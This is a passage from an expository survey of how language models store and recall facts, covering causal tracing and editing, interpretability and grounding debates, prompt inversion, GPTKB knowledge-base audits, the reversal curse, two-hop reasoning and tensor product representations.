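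The edits achieved on average more than 96 per cent of the possible increase in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The researchers also tried other kinds of edit. Tracing results were somewhat related to success when the edit had to recover the true answer from a damaged prompt, which is close to what tracing itself does, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better.

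Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that a fact needs. One of their prompts was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". Their search had two stages:

1. They found the earliest layer after which Merkel's hidden vector needs no further processing. To do this, they copied the vector from one layer into all the later ones and checked whether the model still answered "German". In this example, it was layer 9.
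2. They ran the same prompt with Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English", and used his vectors in the layers they wanted to skip. Sending Merkel's embedding straight to layer 5 made the model answer "English", so that skip was too long. Sending it to layer 4 preserved "German", and so did going from there to layer 8.

They did this for 2,000 prompts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B with 32 layers and Qwen3 8B with 36. No single layer was enough for most facts, and the average path had about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding as one. The path skipped at least one layer in 33.1 per cent of cases in Llama and 78.6 per cent in Qwen.

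The researchers then let the search continue past the point where the first path ended. They found a different set of layers that produced the same answer in 80.1 per cent of cases for Llama and 82.7 per cent for Qwen. These alternative paths were longer and finished nine or ten layers deeper on average. For about a third of the prompts, joining the start of one path to the end of the other produced another working path.

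The search skipped as many layers as it could at each step instead of trying every combination, so it may have missed some paths. But it found paths by interfering with the model, and Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses the deeper ones in ordinary runs or they are left over from training. The depth of the alternative paths also changed when the researchers put something other than Gates's vectors into the skipped layers. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the network can compute a fact in several ways than that it normally does.

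They also offer an explanation for the mismatch between tracing and editing. If an answer depends on several steps, an edit to any one of them can succeed, wherever the fact comes from.

### From a feature to a claim

Suppose someone could name every feature in the vector at "Curie", and the list included "Warsaw", "Paris" and "physics". The list would not show that she was born in Warsaw and worked in Paris, because a fact includes the relation between its parts and the list contains only the parts. The same features would fit someone who was born in Paris and worked in Warsaw.

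Chalmers distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which finds concepts such as "Warsaw", from propositional interpretability, which finds whole claims and the system's attitude to them. The features for "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A system might also represent an earthquake as having happened, as a supposition for the sake of argument, or as a goal. Chalmers uses "belief" and "goal" in a thin sense that doesn't require a mind.

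Chalmers's proposed test for the field is "thought logging", in which a program takes the computational facts about a system and outputs the system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning and an 80 per cent probability that a certain queen move will win. A complete log may be impossible even in principle, because anyone who believes that Curie was born in Warsaw arguably also believes that she was born in Warsaw or Lima, in Warsaw or Oslo, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests logging only the active attitudes, or searching for those that meet some criterion.

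Current methods can produce parts of such a log. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello, then trained probes to read the state of each square from its hidden vectors. When they changed a vector so that the probe read a white tile instead of a black one, the network's moves changed to suit a white tile. The probe had therefore found something that the network used and that can be true or false of the board. Feng and colleagues (2024) came closer to reading whole statements. One of their probes finds names, another finds countries, and a third matches the names to the countries. Together they can output LivesIn(Greg, Italy), which is very close to a triple.

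But the probes in both studies decoded a situation that the input had just presented, such as a game in progress or a short description of who lives where, rather than what the model had learned about the world in training. The researchers also chose in advance what kinds of claim to look for, and knew the right answers. Causal tracing does examine facts stored in the weights, but only one named fact at a time, and Chalmers points out that the results depend heavily on wording. For example, the model appears to process the English "cheese" and the French "fromage" quite separately. Models can also write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences, which need no decoding, but these sentences often misdescribe what happened inside the model and leave a lot out.

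Some questions would remain even with better tools, because there is no agreed theory of what makes a vector represent a claim. Chalmers describes two main ideas. The first is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a vector represents Warsaw if it reliably becomes active when the text concerns Warsaw. The second is that representation depends on how the system uses the state, for example whether amplifying the vector makes the model talk about Warsaw. These ideas can give different answers, since a probe may detect a correlation that the network never uses. Many theorists now combine them, but Chalmers says nobody has anything close to a complete theory.

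*Language Without Propositions* argues that the approach starts from the wrong unit, because models represent the meanings of tokens, while truth belongs to propositions. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" is true, but "Warsaw" alone is neither true nor false. The paper defines a proposition as a separate unit that has a truth value, can be found and changed on its own, and is linked to a state of affairs or to a reliable substitute, such as a curated database. As evidence that models have no such units, it cites an experiment by De Cao and colleagues in which the probability a model gave to "Moscow" as the capital of Russia fell after the researchers corrected its answer for the capital of Namibia to Windhoek.

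This argument depends heavily on how "proposition" is defined. If propositions have to be units that someone can change independently, current models do seem to lack them for stored facts, and the editing results support that. On a looser definition, the Othello network already represents propositions about the board. The paper is also wrong to say that post-training and editing create the middle layers in which Chalmers hopes to find facts, because ordinary next-token training sets the weights of every layer.

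The paper proposes giving each basic proposition its own direction, at right angles to all the others, so that changing one leaves the rest alone. It calls this an idealization and a research programme, and acknowledges that the number of propositions is a problem. GPT-3's embeddings are vectors of 12,288 numbers, so they have room for at most 12,288 directions at right angles to one another, which would not be enough for the birthplaces of the people in a large encyclopedia. Superposition gets around this limit by letting directions overlap, but the overlap makes facts hard to change one at a time.

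### Does "Warsaw" refer to Warsaw?

A log of propositions would consist of words, which leaves open what connects the word "Warsaw" in it to the city. This is Harnad's symbol grounding problem, which he illustrated with a learner of Chinese who has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Bender and Koller argued similarly in 2020 that a language model trained only on text learns which forms of words go together but cannot learn their meaning, because meaning connects those forms to something outside language. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages between two people without ever having encountered the things they write about.

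Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, replies that this relies on the extra premise that a system trained on word forms can't acquire meanings from that training. He considers that an empirical question. Language models have too few parameters to memorize their training text, so they need another way to guess missing words. It helps to have learned, for example, that cars are vehicles. He calls such relations between expressions inferential semantics, and thinks most critics would concede, if pressed, that models have at least this kind of semantics.

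Søgaard looks for evidence of reference in the overall structure of the vectors. Researchers can line up the vector spaces of two languages and extract a bilingual dictionary without using any translated examples. He argues that this would be impossible if the vectors recorded only grammar and relations within each language. Similar mappings connect word vectors to representations of images. He therefore credits models with "weak" reference, which is reference to some representation of the world rather than to the world itself. The bilingual result would not help Harnad's learner much, since a Chinese dictionary and a matching Polish one still only connect words to other words. The images are better evidence, because a photograph of Warsaw has a causal connection with the city.

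Coelho Mollo and Millière base reference on a model's training history instead. Training on human feedback favours internal states that help the model give factually accurate answers, and accuracy depends on the world as well as on other words. Søgaard objects that this leads to absurd results. If a model were already so good that feedback training changed none of its weights, the files from before and after training would be identical, yet only the one from after training would refer to anything.

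He counts Coelho Mollo and Millière among those who hold that only chatbots refer, but that is not quite their position. *Language Without Propositions* quotes them as saying that next-token training alone can sometimes produce states with content about the world. Not everyone finds the consequence absurd, either. Chalmers describes Hilary Putnam's example of a planet where a different substance looks and behaves like water. A person there who was just like someone on Earth would still mean something different by "water", because the liquid around them is different. Philosophers who accept this already hold that two internally identical speakers can refer to different things.

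If they are right, the weights alone can never fully determine which facts a model holds, however well people decode them. An interpreter would also need to know about the model's training and surroundings. Chalmers suggests either giving the interpreter that information or describing the content in neutral terms, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". In practice this is a minor obstacle to identifying facts about Marie Curie, since nobody doubts which woman the training texts were about.

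### Are neural networks unexplainable in principle?

Saba (2024), in *Reinterpreting ‘the Company a Word Keeps’*, thinks no amount of progress will make the stored facts readable from the weights. He calls neural networks "utterly unexplainable" because their knowledge is spread over millions of weights that mean nothing individually. He argues that explaining a result means running the inference backwards, which is impossible in a network, and that a distributed network keeps no symbolic structure that would preserve the meaning of each step. In his example, a system outputs 12, and nobody can tell from the number alone how the system arrived at it, whereas a symbolic program can save the original expression as a tree and look it up.

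The example works against him in one respect, because a person given only the number 12 couldn't reconstruct a symbolic program's calculation either. They would need the saved tree. Researchers can also save a record of a network's run by storing every hidden vector and every intermediate product, and causal tracing relies on this, but they lack labels for the numbers in the record.

Researchers have also labelled some of the directions, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for a tile on the Othello board. When they changed the vectors, the outputs changed as expected from the labels. Hernandez and colleagues approximated whole relations with a single matrix each. An explanation can use these directions and matrices even if Saba is right that individual weights mean little. These results refute the word "utterly", but they do not show that anyone will ever decode all of a model's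 facts, and the parts decoded so far are small.

Saba's alternative is to build word representations from readable lists of properties. He gets the lists by having a language model fill in blanks in sentences such as "Everyone likes to read a ___ book", which produces "popular", "educational" and "famous". He therefore obtains explicit knowledge from the kind of system he considers unexplainable by asking it questions, without examining its weights.

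### Recovering the prompt

A mathematical result also counts against his claim that a network's computations cannot run backwards. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard transformer language model, two different prompts almost certainly never produce the same hidden vector at the last token. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Single steps in a transformer are not injective. The rescaling step, for example, can turn many different vectors into the same one. But the result concerns the whole path from a written prompt to a hidden vector, and there are only finitely many prompts of a given maximum length.

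The proof takes two prompts, s and s′, and measures how far apart their vectors are for a given set of weights θ:

> D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

If D is zero, the vectors are the same. Because the parts of the network are smooth in a strong sense, D is either zero for all weights or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of them, like a line on a sheet of paper. The researchers ruled out the first case by constructing one set of weights that gives the prompts different vectors. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of landing on the thin set. The proof then shows that a training step can stretch and bend the space of weights but cannot flatten a solid region of it onto such a set, so the vectors stay different after any finite number of steps. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and training steps of limited size.

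Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of vectors drawn from 100,000 real prompts, and found no two identical vectors in any of the models they tested. They then wrote an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the model's weights and the hidden vectors at every position in one layer. For "Marie Curie was born in", it would run candidate tokens through the model until one gave the observed vector at the first position, keep that token, and do the same for each later position. In the smallest GPT-2, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

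*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense unless their inputs are restricted. An arbitrary input constructed to give nearly the same output may look nothing like the original. The algorithm avoids this problem by testing only real tokens.

None of this makes a model's facts any easier to check. The algorithm recovers the prompt, which in this example doesn't contain the word "Warsaw". That fact is stored in the weights, and the theorem does not cover the step from training text to weights. Much of the text must be lost in that step, since the weights can't hold all of it. Nikolaou and colleagues also distinguish prompts from training data when they discuss a German data protection authority's view that a model's weights are not personal data. They argue that stored hidden vectors amount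 to the user's own text, but they note that the authority was writing about training data in the weights.

Even when a statement is in the prompt, recovering it does not show whether it is true. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie was born in Paris" produce different hidden vectors, and the algorithm would reconstruct either sentence exactly.

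## Do a model's facts fit together when they are written out?

Nobody can decode a complete list of facts from a model's weights, but people can question the model and write down its answers. Answers written as triples form a knowledge base, which can be checked in the same ways as Wikidata. People can estimate how many of the statements are true and test whether they fit together, for example whether the entry for a woman's husband lists her as his wife.

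### A knowledge base built from answers

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, did this on a large scale with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and called the result GPTKB. They started from one seed entity, Vannevar Bush, whose 1945 essay *As We May Think* anticipated hyperlinks. Their program then repeated three steps:

1. It asks the model for all the facts it can give about the entity, as triples.
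2. It takes the objects of those triples and asks the model which of them are named entities, in order to weed out dates, numbers and descriptive phrases.
3. It puts any new named entities in a queue and asks about each of them in turn.

The program reached MIT in one step from Bush, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. The researchers stopped it after ten layers.

In its raw answers, the model used several names for the same relation, such as "instanceOf" and "isA". Hu and colleagues merged each rarer name into the common name with the most similar embedding, if the two were close enough. This reduced the number of relation names from 788,000 to 567,000. They also merged entries for people who had the same birth date, similar names and at least 30 per cent of their triples in common.

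For *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) questioned GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in mid-2025, though newer ones have since overtaken it. The run took 18 days, cost $14,136 in fees and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. Only 43 per cent of the entities appear in Wikidata, so a test built from Wikidata would have missed many of them. Some of the entities probably don't exist, since web searches could not confirm 11.3 per cent of them.

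The researchers took 1,000 triples at random, searched the web for each and had an automatic judge decide whether the results supported it. The judge rated 75.5 per cent true, 5 per cent plausible and 19.5 per cent false. The researchers then assessed 100 triples by hand and found 75 per cent correct and 14 per cent wrong. They could not settle the rest, mostly because parts of the triples made no sense. The close agreement on 75 per cent is partly luck, because a sample of 100 only places the true figure between roughly 66 and 83 per cent. The larger sample narrows the range to about three points either way, but that range reflects only chance in the sampling, not mistakes by the judge.

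### The missing half of a marriage

A logic-based store does not have to contain every consequence of its facts, because rules can derive them:

```
symmetry   (Marie Curie, spouse, Pierre Curie)
           therefore: (Pierre Curie, spouse, Marie Curie)

inverse    (Marie Curie, child, Irène Curie)
           therefore: (Irène Curie, parent, Marie Curie)

chain      (Marie Curie, spouse, Pierre Curie)
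           (Pierre Curie, born in, Paris)
           therefore: (Marie Curie, spouse's birthplace, Paris)
```

Someone has to write each rule, but the rule then applies to every entity in the store, including any that editors add later. If an editor corrects Pierre's birthplace, the answer to where Marie's husband was born changes too.

*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) checked whether version 1.5 records symmetric relations in both directions. Among the 20 most frequent symmetric relations, "sibling" was the most complete, with 23 per cent of its triples present in both directions, followed by "spouse" with 16 per cent. In the version drawn from GPT-4o-mini, only 8,000 of 318,000 spouse triples (2.5 per cent) had a counterpart. The stronger model used for version 1.5 did better but still left out most of the counterparts.

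A fact could be missing from the knowledge base only because the crawler stopped after ten layers. Ghosh and colleagues therefore took 100 spouse triples without a counterpart and asked GPT-4.1 for the missing half. It gave the right name in 9 per cent of cases, gave no answer in 13 per cent and made something up in the rest. They concluded that the model cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric, but the test does not establish this, because a model could correctly treat marriage as mutual and still fail to recall whom an obscure person married. Some of the 100 triples were probably also false, given the error rate of the whole collection.

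Applying a symmetry rule to the finished knowledge base would fill the gaps in a few minutes, but it would also copy every false marriage into the other spouse's entry.

The audit also found about 112,000 subjects with an alias that the knowledge base listed as a separate entity. These duplicates inflate the number of entities by at least 2 per cent. In the earlier version, the river Elbe had five entries under slightly different names, three of which gave its length as 1,094 kilometres and two as 1,091. Wikidata would keep both lengths under one identifier, where an editor could see the conflict. Under "children", version 1.5 gives names for some people and a number for others.

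The audit did not find more errors about little-known subjects. As the crawl moved away from Vannevar Bush, fewer entities had a Wikidata entry, but the share of true triples showed no clear decline. However, the crawler left the selection of facts to the model. It requested fewer facts about less popular subjects and allowed an empty answer for unknown ones, so the audit measured how often the model's statements were right, but not how much it left out.

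Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, instead asked fixed questions about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually complete it, or answer a question about it, after reading the passage that precedes it in the original article. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited fifth of pages, and it could answer ordinary questions about 84.6 per cent of those without written reasoning. For the least visited fifth, the figures were 94.5 and 63.3 per cent. Obscurity therefore affected whether the model could answer ordinary questions about a fact much more than whether it had encoded the fact.

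Most of the errors in GPTKB concerned real subjects. Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 triples that they could not verify as correct, and 32 of them had the wrong object, usually something closely related to the right one. For example, GPTKB listed William McKinley as the representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, but by their account he had represented the 17th.

### Ten runs of the same crawl

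In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested whether repeated crawls of a model return the same triples, as repeated downloads of a database do. They ran small crawls on three topics: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the German stock index DAX 40. They repeated each crawl ten times with GPT-4.1-mini, using the same prompts and a temperature of 0, the setting at which a program always picks the most probable token. In principle, this should give identical output every time, but commercially hosted models still vary a little.

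The runs were similar in size, with about 1,670 named entities for Babylon and a typical variation of 12 per cent, but their contents differed considerably. The average overlap between two runs was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the sitcom and 0.51 for the stock index. Overlap is the number of entities in both runs divided by the number in at least one. If two runs each list 100 entities and share 50, the overlap is 50 out of 150, or 0.33. About half to two thirds of the entities in one run therefore appeared in the other in exactly the same words. With close paraphrases included, the share was 58 to 69 per cent.

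Some of this variation comes from the method of crawling. If one run omits a triple, the program never queries the model about the entity in it, or about anything that entity would have led to. But the answers about a single entity also varied. One run produced 14 triples about Hammurabi and another produced 40, including the same 14. Starting from a different seed or raising the temperature to 1 made little difference, but changing the language of the prompts made a big one. Only 28 per cent of entities had a close match in another language's run, even after machine translation into English, which adds errors of its own.

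A crawl of a model may never end because the model, unlike a database, can always generate another answer. GPT-4.1-mini finished a crawl about Babylon in English in about three hours, but its crawls in Italian, German and French were still running after 96 hours, when the researchers stopped them. They also stopped the English crawls of Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken at 96 hours, although two other models finished in about an hour. By then Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million triples, compared with GPT-4.1-mini's 11,700. Llama 4 Scout's triples included made-up Wikidata identifiers and an entry for Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. Teuken kept adding the same syllable to the name of a Babylonian king, and the program counted each longer version as a new entity.

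### The reversal curse

GPTKB cannot show why a triple is missing, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's training data. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, avoided this problem by teaching models invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings. A third set of facts appeared in both orders, to show the model that such statements can be reversed.

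When a question followed the order of the training sentences, the largest GPT-3 gave the correct description in 50 per cent of cases and the correct name in 96.7 per cent. When the question reversed that order, its accuracy was 0 and 0.1 per cent. Given the description, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models, more data and different training settings did not help.

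They also asked GPT-4 about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they asked for the child of each parent, it answered correctly for only 33 per cent, even with ten attempts per question. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid discussing private individuals, but earlier Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

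The failure affects facts stored in the weights. If the prompt contains "A is B", a model such as GPT-4 can easily work out "B is A". The failure fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, in which the network gathers a subject's attributes at the subject's name. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of ..." gives the network attributes to retrieve at "Barrington" but none at the film's title.

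A fair test of the reversal curse must also use a valid inverse of each relation. "Who was born in Warsaw?" has a huge number of right answers, so a model is not wrong just because it doesn't reply "Marie Curie". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the curse in terms of each relation's valid inverse, and warns that simply swapping A and B in "A is B" may not produce one.

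These results no longer describe the best models. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models with questions that had a single answer in each direction. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of its encoded facts in the direction of the source text and 74 per cent in reverse. When it could reason in writing first, the gap shrank from nine points to two. The questions differ from those about celebrities' parents, so the figures don't exactly measure progress since GPT-4, but a nine-point gap is much smaller than a complete failure to recall facts in reverse would produce.

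In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. A simpler explanation is that when "Daphne Barrington" is among the options, a model can use the forward fact to check what she directed, so it may never need the reverse one. Written reasoning could help in the same way, by letting the model propose names and check them.

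Other researchers tried to fix the problem in training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported about 80 per cent accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, which has a different training objective, and 0 per cent for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. This greatly improved the models' performance on reversal tasks.

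In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) asked what such cures change inside a model. They trained models to restore words hidden from a sentence. On the invented celebrities, this brought reverse accuracy to 86.4 per cent for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, and to 45 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Accuracy dropped to zero when the researchers never hid the name that the reverse question asks for, which shows that the models had learned to give the name only because training had made them predict it.

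They then compared the models' internal vectors for a fact and its reverse, and found them far apart. Given the step from one fact to another, a probe could not tell whether the second was the reverse of the first or some other fact, which in Gemma's case could be an unrelated one. This suggests that the models learned a fact and its reverse separately, with no rule connecting them. But the probe could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated connection may exist.

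### Two facts in one step

Two-hop questions, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", are an experimental counterpart to the chain rule. A model has to recall both who Russ's spouse is and where that person was born in a single pass through its layers, unless it first writes down that Russ is married to Hay.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 chains of a person, a spouse and the spouse's birthplace, and trained four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 chains, the training included the two-hop question, which asks where the person's spouse was born, with its answer. For the other 243, it included only the two separate facts, to test whether the models could combine them. The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the middle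 step, but did no better than chance when they could not.

The order of the layers does not seem to explain the models' failure. The network has to find "Hay" before it can look up Hay's birthplace, so it would fail if the birthplace were stored in an earlier layer than the marriage. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and the models should have answered about half of the questions. The researchers also forced the right order by training only the lower layers on marriages and only the middle layers on birthplaces, and accuracy did not improve. Training a middle layer to represent the spouse did not help either.

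The models could, however, combine two invented facts that appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also often combine an invented fact with one from their original training. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, for example, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. Language models can therefore sometimes chain facts without writing out the steps, but their success depends on how and when they learned the facts, whereas a database's chain rule works regardless of how or when someone entered them.

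A model can also answer a question about real facts correctly without combining them, because it may have read the final answer in training. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues ask models questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They exclude any question whose starting point (here, Johansson) and answer may have appeared together in the training text. Balesni and colleagues attribute much, but not all, of models' success on ordinary two-hop questions to memorized answers.

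The difficulty persists in more recent work. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which a model found the middle entity but its upper layers often failed to use it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), part of the series that gave the estimate of two bits per parameter, reports an even simpler test. The prompt gives three people's birth years and matches each of three other people with one of the first three born in the same year. The model must then give the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3 per cent. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50 per cent, and mostly lost that advantage when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text. All the facts were in the prompt, so poor memory can't explain the low scores.

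These were research models with fairly modest training. Balesni and colleagues found signs that the gap between answering immediately and answering after written reasoning narrows in larger models. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a way to narrow the gap through training, by supervising a model's intermediate states. Models trained this way answered two-hop questions almost as accurately as models that reasoned in writing.

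### Edits that stop at one fact

If a fact changes, the facts that follow from it should change too. An edit that gives a man a new son, for instance, should also give the man's daughter a new brother. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of these "ripple effects" with about 5,000 edits. The editing methods of the time, including ROME, often changed the one fact without consistently changing those that follow from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any method that changed the weights.

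One reason is that ROME changes a fact in only one direction, as in the Space Needle example. Similarly, an edit to one fact may not change others that depend on it. If a model has memorized the birthplace of Marie Curie's husband as a fact about her, it will still answer "Paris" after someone edits Pierre's birthplace. The methods in that test are now several years old, and its scores are weak evidence about later ones. But any method that changes one association at a time has the same problem unless the model derives the other facts from that association.

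### How much depends on the question?

These results may reflect the prompt as much as the model. Hu and colleagues' prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones. In the first GPTKB, 860,000 entities had 10 triples and 66,000 had 50, so the size of an entry depends partly on the numbers in the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that a better prompt might bring out more facts, and regard their results as a lower bound on what the model knows. That is fair for the true statements, but not for the total of 100 million in version 1.5, which includes roughly 20 million false ones. Giordano and Razniewski varied the seed, language, temperature and model, but left the wording of the prompt for later work.

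The objection has less force against the controlled experiments. Berglund and colleagues used several prompts and measured the probability of the right name directly, so their result does not depend on the wording of one question. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions, and found no significant effect on overall performance in any of 104 statistical tests. Because those tests compared overall results, a change of wording could still make a model recall some facts it had missed and miss as many that it had recalled.

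What a model can state depends on how someone asks, whereas a database either contains a triple or doesn't, however the query is worded. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts tested by Calderon and colleagues, judging by their answers when the original passage came first. Yet without written reasoning, they failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent of the facts reliably when asked in different wordings and in both directions.

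## Do language models reason with symbols?

The failures to reverse and chain facts suggest that a model does not apply general rules to the facts it has stored. But most research on symbolic reasoning in language models concerns material in the prompt, such as a sentence to rephrase, a sum or a puzzle.

### Systematicity and the binding problem

The debate predates language models. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that neural networks could not explain thought, because thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A symbol system explains this because both sentences combine the same parts by the same rules. A neural network doesn't, since someone could build one that handles only one of the sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might be systematic by implementing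 a symbol system, but in their view the symbols would then explain the behaviour, and the network would be only the means of implementing them.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that networks can come close to being symbol systems without fully being them. He also worked out how a vector could hold a symbolic structure. Adding the word vectors together isn't enough, because addition ignores order. If the vector for "cats" is (1, 0), the one for "dogs" is (0, 1) and the one for "chase" is (1, 1), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to (2, 2). A network has to record which animal does the chasing as well as which animals are present. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

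Smolensky's solution, from 1990, is the tensor product representation. It gives a vector to each role, such as subject or object, as well as to each filler, the word that occupies the role. The tensor product of a filler and a role, written f ⊗ r, is a grid of numbers made by multiplying every number in f by every number in r. The grids for all the pairs are then added up. In this invented example, the verb is left out because it is the same in both sentences:

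```
cats = (1, 0)   dogs = (0, 1)   subject = (1, 1)   object = (1, −1)

"cats chase dogs"
cats ⊗ subject      dogs ⊗ object       sum
1   1               0   0               1   1
0   0               1  −1               1  −1

"dogs chase cats"
dogs ⊗ subject      cats ⊗ object       sum
0   0               1  −1               1  −1
1   1               0   0               1   1
```

The sums now differ, and a simple calculation recovers the words. Multiplying each row of the sum by (0.5, 0.5), number by number, and adding the products gives the subject, which is (1, 0), or "cats", for the first sentence and (0, 1), or "dogs", for the second. Zhang and McCoy (2026) show in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that this "unbinding" is exact as long as no role's vector is a weighted sum of the others. No single number in the grid belongs to the subject or the object, so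 someone who looked at the numbers one by one would see no structure.

A network could instead have a separate direction for every combination of token and role, such as "cats as subject". With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and 20 roles, that would take about a million directions, and learning one would not help with any other. Tensor products need only 50,277 vectors, one for each token and each role. Binding "Warsaw" to a birthplace role and "Paris" to a workplace role in the vector at "Curie" would also show which city she was born in, which cannot be read from a plain list of features.

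### Replacing hidden vectors with a formula

Smolensky's proposal was about how someone could design a network. Thirty-six years later, he and three colleagues tested whether ordinary networks learn such representations without anyone designing them in. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, approximate a network's hidden vectors with

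> W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

The sum covers every pair of filler and role in the input. W reshapes the resulting grid into a vector of the right length, and b adds a constant. The method, called DISCOVER, has three steps:

1. The researchers run the network on many inputs and save its hidden vectors. They also decide what the fillers and roles in those inputs are.
2. They adjust f, r, W and b until the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the saved ones.
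3. On new inputs, they replace the network's vectors with the formula's and let the rest of the network continue. If the output is still correct, the formula has captured what the network needed.

The first tests used small networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the formula's average accuracy was at least 97 per cent for every combination of task and network design. When all letters had the same role, so that the formula recorded which letters were present but not their order, it did poorly.

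The next test used seven language models: Gemma 3 27B, the largest GPT-2, GPT-OSS 20B, Pythia 12B, Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the words of a sentence or list from the hidden vector at the full stop after it, where a model could gather information about everything before it. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was right every time, both with the model's own vectors and with the formula's. For sentences with more varied grammar, it did better with the formula's vectors. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, for example, the decoder's accuracy rose from 71 to 96 per cent. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the model's vectors are a noisy version of a symbolic structure, and that the formula removes the noise.

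The seven-model test shows that the vectors contain the structure, but not that the models use it, because the added decoder produced the output. The researchers tested whether a model uses the structure only in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting English sentences, such as putting them into the passive. The prompts made it answer at once, without written reasoning. The researchers then replaced the hidden vectors for every token of the question, in all 25 layers they examined. GPT-OSS still answered almost as well as before. The largest drop was 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic.

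They could also edit one part of a structure by subtracting one filler-role pair and adding another. For example, they changed the vectors for the prompt −2 + 3 × −4 so that 8 replaced 3, which should change the model's answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked in about 98 per cent of cases. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they could move "polite" from the object to the subject, and GPT-OSS would then rewrite the sentence as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3 per cent of the time. To change a word, they mostly needed to edit only that word's vectors, but moving a word worked much less well unless they also edited the vectors at later tokens.

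A formula with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost anything, so the researchers also kept some pairs out of its training. For instance, they might never show it a list with C in third place. The formula still did much better than chance on these pairs for nearly all the networks, though GPT-OSS's arithmetic was an exception. The formula could do this only if the network itself combined letters and places in a regular way.

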